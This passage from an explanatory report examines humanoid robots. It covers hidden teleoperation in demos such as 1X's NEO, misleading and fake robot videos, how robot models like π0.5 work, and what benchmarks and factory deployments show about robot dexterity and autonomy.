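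The Wall Street Journal published a video test on the same day. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that a voice introduced itself to the reviewer as "a remote operator in a different room in the building". A person also controlled all the movements in an early press test described by SMARTmania. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

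These results point to limits in the robot's body, its balance software or the controls. They are not evidence against NEO's AI, because a person was making the decisions. An AI system would avoid the operator's delay, but it would have to use the same hands and legs.

Here is what 1X and reviewers have described so far:

| Task | Who was or will be in control |
|---|---|
| Fetching water and folding clothes in the press test | An operator |
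| Answering the door and putting away dishes in the launch video | NEO, according to 1X |
| Opening doors, fetching items and switching off lights after delivery | NEO, according to 1X |
| Chores that NEO has not learned | A 1X Expert, by appointment |
| Cooking | Nobody at first, because 1X blocks it |

The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had not tested NEO himself, watched the Journal's video and remarked that everything in it was teleoperated. He gave 1X credit for labelling the two scenes in its own video where NEO acted alone. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder, replied that every action the video presented as AI was "100% autonomous". He hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot" in 2026.

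1X was much more open than Tesla had been a year earlier. Its launch statement described the human helpers, and SMARTmania observes that the company had turned them into a feature of the product. But the statement did not make clear how much the helpers would do. It listed folding laundry among the chores that NEO handles, although an operator had done the folding in the press test. The video labeled some scenes, and viewers had to infer that an unlabeled scene might involve a person. The text of 1X's launch post on X, which got 69 million impressions, contained no label.

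The rules for remote control in customers' homes are clearer. An Expert can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled, and only after the owner approves the connection by voice command or phone. The lights around NEO's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the camera picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Lights like these would also be a good way to show viewers of promotional videos when a person is controlling the robot, if companies agreed on a colour.

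### NEO's World Model and its first customers

1X says NEO will need its human helpers less and less. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced its "World Model", which generates a short video of the robot doing a requested task and then converts the video into movements. The model learned from internet video and recordings from robots, and the company says the model can handle objects and places it has never encountered.

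The announcement called this "the first major step toward a future where robots can teach themselves" to do anything that people can. Dreyfus criticised this kind of language. If NEO can do an unfamiliar chore this way, that is some evidence of generality, but people at 1X built the model, chose its data and trained it. SMARTmania reports that the robot still had trouble with pouring and drawing, and that the model needed 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement. If NEO stopped to plan each five-second stretch, a task with one minute of movement would take almost three and a half minutes.

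Customers' experience would be better evidence than company videos, but there is little of it yet. 1X received orders for 10,000 robots in five days, though each required only a refundable $200 deposit, 1% of the full price. In April 2026, the company wrote in *NEO Factory* that some customers would receive their robots that year and others later. It was giving priority to its own employees, who would test NEO at home.

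Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* noted in October that the delivery dates were company plans rather than evidence of widespread use. In November, SMARTmania still wrote that deliveries to American customers should happen by the end of the year. So Børnich's hope for 2026 remained largely untested outside the company as the year ended.

### An invented robot and a staged malfunction

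A robot video can mislead even when nobody is steering the robot. In 2026, Qualia, a small company that makes software for training robots, posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes. In the caption, the company said it made robots work "on the floor, not in a demo". The movements were so lifelike that viewers wondered whether the robot was real, and one asked whether it was "a real collab".

Qualia's founder, Fabian Kerj, replied, "The humanoid is not a real robot," and added that the video had got people's attention. Futurism notes that Google DeepMind had recently chosen Qualia as a partner in its European robotics programme, which may have made the video more believable. The video was not even evidence that a machine with such hands existed, as a teleoperated demonstration would have been.

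A clip from Indonesia misled people in the opposite direction. In July 2026, millions of people watched a humanoid strike martial-arts poses, lunge at the people around it and kick some of its "colleagues". Newsbeast reports that many took this for a malfunction. The robot's operators had programmed the moves in advance and posted the video on TikTok to show off its agility.

The month before, a Unitree G1 robot in a blue clown wig really had kicked a small child at a public show. The child walked into its path during a programmed spinning kick. The robot had no hostile purpose of the kind the Indonesian clip suggested. The incident was frightening because the robot apparently carried on with its routine instead of responding to the child, when a more autonomous robot might have stopped.

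### How often makers say who is in control

On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked whether ten videos from six robot makers, or the makers' own pages about them, stated that the robot was acting by itself:

| Maker | Videos | Statement about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Autonomous |
| AGIBOT | 1 | Partly labelled |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
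| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because the video had no captions to read |

Half of the videos therefore left the question unanswered, and none of the nine that Token Runner checked indicated when a person was steering. But the sample is very small and mostly reflects the habits of six companies, and all three clear statements came from Figure. One video is also a poor guide to a company's practice. The X post launching Unitree's H2-X robot had 14.7 million impressions and no label, but Unitree had labelled another post "Fully Autonomous" the month before.

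A missing label does not show that a person was in control, because the robot may have been acting alone. The label "autonomous" is only the maker's claim. The count therefore measures how often companies say whether a person was steering the robot, and it cannot establish how often one was.

In February 2026, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Robotları Kontrol Eden İnsan Operatörler Gizleniyor!* that a comprehensive Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study had found hidden operators across the industry. Yeni Akit went further in *Çarpıcı rapor ortaya çıktı! Otonom robotlar hakkında yeni gerçek*, saying MIT had shown that most humanoids marketed as autonomous depend on remote operators.

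The original was an article in MIT Technology Review, a magazine that MIT owns but whose journalists work independently of the university's researchers. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) names the magazine and dates the article 23 February, although the headline calls it an "academic report". In DigiconAsia's summary, people "frequently" steer robots that appear autonomous, a weaker claim than "most".

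The difference matters because a university study would need a sample and a count to find that "most" robots are teleoperated, and neither Turkish article gives these. The reporting can still be right that the practice is common, and Miller's observations support it, but it provides no measured share to quote.

It is also unclear how much labels would help. No published experiment seems to have compared groups who watch the same robot demonstration with and without being told that a person is steering. Researchers could easily run one by randomly assigning viewers to see a "teleoperated" label, an "autonomous" label or no label, then asking what the robot could do in the viewers' own kitchens. If people who saw no label gave nearly the same answers as those who saw "autonomous", leaving labels out would clearly be misleading. Comments under viral clips can't settle this, because confused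 or angry people are more likely to write them.

### Whether remote control leads to autonomy

Sanctuary AI accepts that transparency is important, but argues that asking whether a robot is acting autonomously "misses the bigger picture". Robots need demonstrations to learn from, so teleoperating a robot today helps a company build an autonomous one. Sanctuary AI says that its robots can work autonomously, and that people control them in most of its "Robots Doing Stuff" videos.

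A robot that can pour coffee under human control is still real engineering, because it has the motors, joints and sensors for the job, which many earlier robots lacked. Remote help may remain useful after robots become mostly autonomous. The chief executive of the robot maker Zeroth has argued that homes will need it for safety.

The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says that its factory robot, AIR, starts every job under an operator's control and learns from recordings of that work until it can do the task alone, typically within a month. The operator then handles anything new. This is the company's account of its own product, but a customer could check it.

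Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars being spent on their training. A large part of his case is that human dexterity depends on touch, which most training data leaves out. This is a strong objection to learning from ordinary video. It is weaker against recordings that include touch, such as those Sanctuary AI describes, though a robot's sensors still detect much less than human skin does.

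Teleoperation alone can't decide between the two views, because it shows only what a robot's body can do with a person's judgement. Giving the robot its own judgement might take a month, as Embodied AI says of its factory tasks, or much longer. A better measure would be the share of a robot's work that still needs an operator, and whether that share falls when the robot moves to a new place. 1X could publish how many NEO chores require an Expert each month. A steady fall in that number would support its account far better than another video, if owners kept asking for equally difficult chores.

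The objection about disclosure holds whichever side is right about the technology. Investors put more than $6 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, and customers are placing deposits on robots that few of them have seen in person. A company can defend teleoperation as good engineering and still tell these people when it is using it, and disclosure should do the company little harm if teleoperation is as respectable as its defenders say.

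Miller objects partly because operating these robots takes intensive training, yet nobody on stage acknowledges the operators. She also calls the autonomy in headlines "a performance" rather than a real feature. That is true of the hug, but it seems too sweeping as a general claim. Miller counts repairs and months of failed attempts as hidden labour, but every complicated machine needs such work. A robot that opens a bottle with nobody steering it has done so autonomously, even after months of failed attempts. The evidence for its intelligence depends on whether a person was making the decisions at the time and how often the robot succeeds.

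### Questions to ask about a robot video

Four questions cover most of what a viewer needs to know. Only the maker can answer some of them, so a missing answer is worth noticing.

- Who is steering? A useful statement covers walking, hand movements and speech separately, since a robot can balance by itself while one person moves its arms and another talks. It should also distinguish a robot that responds to its surroundings from one that replays a routine.
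- How many takes did it need? A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). The successful take would look the same as one from a robot that never fails. In the laboratory Miller studied, months of failures at opening a bottle preceded one second of finished video.
- What speed is it playing at? At four times the real speed, a one-minute trip to the refrigerator takes 15 seconds. People or clocks in the background can help to reveal this, and frequent cuts can hide long pauses.
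- Was the setting new to the robot? A kitchen where the robot has practised for weeks, with every cup in its usual place, tests much less than a stranger's kitchen does. The most convincing video would be a single take at normal speed in which a visitor brings the cups and decides where to put them.

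## What humanoid robots do when measured

Even an honest video of a robot working by itself can't show how often the robot succeeds or how well it would work elsewhere. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that a robot may be able to pour a glass of wine, but that pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than doing one backflip on stage. He thinks only large-scale tests in real surroundings can measure that ability.

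Many of these tests use robot arms mounted on wheels or a table instead of humanoids, since the hands do the difficult part. A humanoid with the same software would have the same difficulties and also have to stay upright.

### From camera image to movement

Many of the most capable robots now run on a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can output movements as well as words. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, explain how Physical Intelligence's model of that name controls a two-armed robot on wheels:

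1. The model receives camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, such as "clean the bedroom".
2. It writes down the next subtask, such as "pick up pillow".
3. It generates a short sequence of movements for that subtask.
4. Simple controllers move the motors towards these targets, which change 50 times a second. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.
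5. The model looks at new pictures and continues.

If o is what the robot senses, ℓ the instruction, s the subtask and a the movements, the model splits the problem like this:

$$P(a, s \mid o, \ell) = P(s \mid o, \ell)\; P(a \mid o, s)$$

The last term doesn't contain ℓ, so once the model has written "pick up pillow", it moves the same way whether the owner asked for a tidy bedroom or just for the pillow. The split also lets the model learn the two halves from different material. It can learn what belongs in a bedroom from the web, and how to grip things from robots that have never been in one.

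Each target consists of 18 or 19 numbers, so a second of movement takes at least 900. The model starts with random numbers and corrects them in ten steps. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.1 and the random starting value is 0.9. During training, the model learns to estimate the difference, 0.8. In use, it removes a tenth of that difference at each step and arrives at 0.1. The random start is useful when there are several good movements, such as reaching for either of two cups, because a model that averaged its examples might reach for the space between them.

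### Why sprinting is easier than picking up a can

Robots usually learn to run and dance by practising in a computer simulation of their body and the ground. An algorithm reinforces movements that keep the simulated robot upright and close to the desired motion. The result is a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next action. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and their falls damage no hardware. Developers vary simulated details, such as the floor's grip, so that the policy still works on a real robot.

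Dancing suits this method because "the floor doesn't do anything", as the robotics executive Brian Machado says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a hand closes on them, and a simulation has to predict how. Moving around also requires less precision than handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

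Athletic performance has improved quickly. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20 seconds. Unitree's robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs at China's Spring Festival Gala in 2025, and did spins and backflips there a year later.

Yet Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot, and that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. A common explanation is that human perception and movement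 evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are.

The sprint shows that robots can now learn to move fast on firm ground, which weakens part of the paradox. The paradox still describes object handling well. In the same year that AI systems proved theorems that experts had been unable to prove, robots often failed at chores that children can do.

Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, warns that people misread athletic videos for a related reason. A person who dances well can also carry a tray and open a door, so viewers assume that a dancing humanoid can too. They would not assume this of a dancing robot arm. Hurst says many start-ups "prey on that" to raise money. He has an interest in criticising competitors, but learning a dance in simulation would not teach a robot to open a jar.

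### Cleaning homes the robot had never seen

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%.

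Black and colleagues report consistent success in all three homes, but Rivière and Denain note that the robot often fails on its first try. The scoring rule also gives the same score to a robot that always moves half the dishes and one that clears the sink on every other attempt, though the difference would matter to an owner.

In a further experiment, Black and colleagues tested in mock rooms how the variety of training locations affected the model's performance in unfamiliar places. They trained versions of it on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test rooms, so being in an unfamiliar room hardly reduced its performance on these chores.

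Training in more locations helped the robot pick out named items, but improvement was slower for kinds of object missing from the robot data than for new examples of familiar kinds, such as a different cup. Removing the web data from training made little difference to ordinary chores, but made the model significantly worse with unfamiliar kinds of object. Black and colleagues suspect that the model had learned about these objects from captions and pictures in the web data. If so, general knowledge from the web carried over to physical work, which is a modest sign of generality.

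An unfamiliar task is a harder test than an unfamiliar room. Physical Intelligence's later model π0.6 folded 50 new items of clothing in a new home, but it had practised folding. Its successor, π0.7, nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not been trained to do, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The company sees this as a sign that the model can combine old skills in new ways. A near miss on an untrained task is more interesting than another success on a practised one, though one example gives no success rate.

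Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models show a similar limit. *Media Monitor* reports that they can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Rivière and Denain report that Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. They found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped case, where it is hard to see. They advise against assuming that a skill transfers to new settings unless someone has shown that it does.

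### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges that he called the Humanoid Olympics. They included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. An eight-year-old could do most of them, but Holson thought getting robots to do them would take new research. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had completed ten of them.

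The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. At that success rate, a robot given five chores would complete all five about 4% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

People had also taught the robots each task separately by steering them through it repeatedly. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, they recorded 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of work. Since an operator could turn the sock using the same arms and grippers, the robot's later failures probably came mostly from the model's perception and control.

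Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Longer jobs are also harder because the robot has to remember what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's latest model at that time could keep track of up to 15 minutes by condensing what it had seen into text, much as software agents rely on notes.

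### Comparing robots in several laboratories

Most of these results come from the developers, who choose the tasks and the rooms. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions were free to choose their own tasks and rooms. They used the same type of robot to compare seven general-purpose policies in pairs. Atreya and colleagues calculated a ranking from more than 600 of these comparisons and found it more accurate than the ranking from conventional centralised tests.

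A developer cannot easily practise for a test that strangers devise in their own laboratories. But Pertsch also worked on π0.5, so RoboArena is not fully independent of the companies. The ranking is also only relative, so the best of the seven policies could still fail at most of its tasks.

Some RoboArena entries have had too few trials to rank with confidence. A policy that wins seven of its first ten comparisons, for example, could have a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some volunteer teams did not finish their assigned comparisons, and that RoboArena now marks policies with small samples. One of the marked policies, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place.

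### Robots in warehouses, factories and laundries

Amazon and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler use Digit, Agility's humanoid, to pick up and carry items. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Agility has deployed hundreds of these robots. That figure doesn't show how many hours they work or how often people have to step in. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that moving boxes in a controlled setting is feasible but a robot butler is still out of reach.

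Other humanoids are not as far along. Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon's AEON at a BMW factory were still in testing, according to an AFP report from a robotics summit in May 2026, relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. According to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*, under 10% of the previous year's humanoids are in real-world use, and most buyers are universities.

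Rivière and Denain collected more detailed results, from humanoids and other robots that act without human control:

| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Source of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots moving varied items or boxes | Over 99% | Similar or faster | Interviews with roboticists |
| DYNA Robotics folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% | The company |
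| CATL humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | Similar | The company |
| Figure humanoid sorting packages for an hour | 95% | 25% | The company |
| Physical Intelligence folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 20% | The company |
| Physical Intelligence folding jeans | 75% | 10% or less | The company |

The success rates are highest where the objects are uniform or the building suits the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for instance, is a fixed arm that works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Physical Intelligence's robots handle more varied clothes and fail more often. But the companies ran different tests, so the table can't show how well DYNA's robot would handle jeans.

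Some of the figures should also be read with care. DYNA's robot folded just over 850 napkins in its 24 hours without human help, or about one every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, a person would take a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. The company's commercial record is stronger evidence. It folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks.

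Rivière and Denain do not regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But Figure's package sorter works at a quarter of a worker's speed, so in 20 hours it does only five hours of human work. It would have to reach 40% of human speed to replace an eight-hour shift. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot folding.

Novelty is the more serious problem. At a pharmacy warehouse in China that Understanding AI visited in May, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, though the company said newer versions were twice as fast. Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product, whereas a new employee who had learned to pick up one box would not need another lesson for the next.

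### Will more data produce dexterity?

The lack of touch data is only part of the case Brooks made against today's humanoids in September 2025. Developers often say neural networks mastered speech, images and text by learning from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had first found good ways to represent each kind of data. Networks for images, for example, keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same shapes everywhere in the picture. These methods built on technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, and no comparable technology exists for touch.

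A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He also thinks developers are wrong to teach robots a policy, which turns current sensor readings into an action, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

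The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable. It is weaker evidence that dexterity requires touch, because the woman did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. Physical Intelligence's robot likewise turned a key in a lock without any force sensing, but it took about five times as long as a person and had probably practised on that lock. π0.5 also writes down subtasks before it moves, which is a simple form of the planning Brooks asks for, although this planning doesn't use touch.

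Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. CATL may already have a counterexample, though so far the only evidence is the company's claim about one task. It says its humanoids match human speed with 99% reliability when handling connectors attached to flexible cables, which are notoriously difficult for robots because they twist and sag. If that is true and the robots earn more than they cost, Brooks's forecast has failed.

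Hurst and LeCun also reject the idea that more data is the answer. *Media Monitor* reports that Hurst calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and that LeCun told an audience at Davos in January that no company building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. LeCun's claim now seems too strong, since Digit does simple but useful work. Huang's claim the same month that humanoids would match human ability during 2026 looks much less accurate.

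Developers reply that robots have had too little data so far. Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot gave this as the reason full autonomy at scale is not yet possible. The Toyota Research Institute has some evidence that broad training helps. It adapted one broadly trained model to each task and compared it with models trained on a single task. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

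The experiment with 104 locations also supports the developers, but it is evidence for more varied data rather than more data, since every version of the model learned from the same number of examples. It also tested only familiar chores in new rooms. More varied data has made robots much better at coping with new places and somewhat better with new objects. For new tasks, there is little evidence beyond the sweet potato example, and a robot in a home would keep facing new tasks.

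### What clumsy robots imply about general intelligence

Clumsy robots do not count against a claim of AGI under the definitions from Google DeepMind's researchers or Hendrycks and colleagues, but they do under Wozniak's coffee test. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, whether they count depends on how much economically valuable work is manual.

The robots are still relevant even if intelligence is defined as thinking alone. Their bodies could handle the sock and the orange when people steered them. Part of what the models lacked was the ability to see how an object lay and predict what it would do next, which many people would count as intelligence.

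Blaming language models for this is still risky, because a robot has to choose its movements many times a second, while Astra can reason about a problem for hours. Tests in which language models control robots provide more direct evidence. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models operate simulated and real robots, using controls that ranged from direct motor commands to more general instructions. A model that succeeded with general instructions but failed with motor commands would probably have understood the task and lacked only the physical skill. If it failed with both, a lack of physical skill would be a less convincing explanation.
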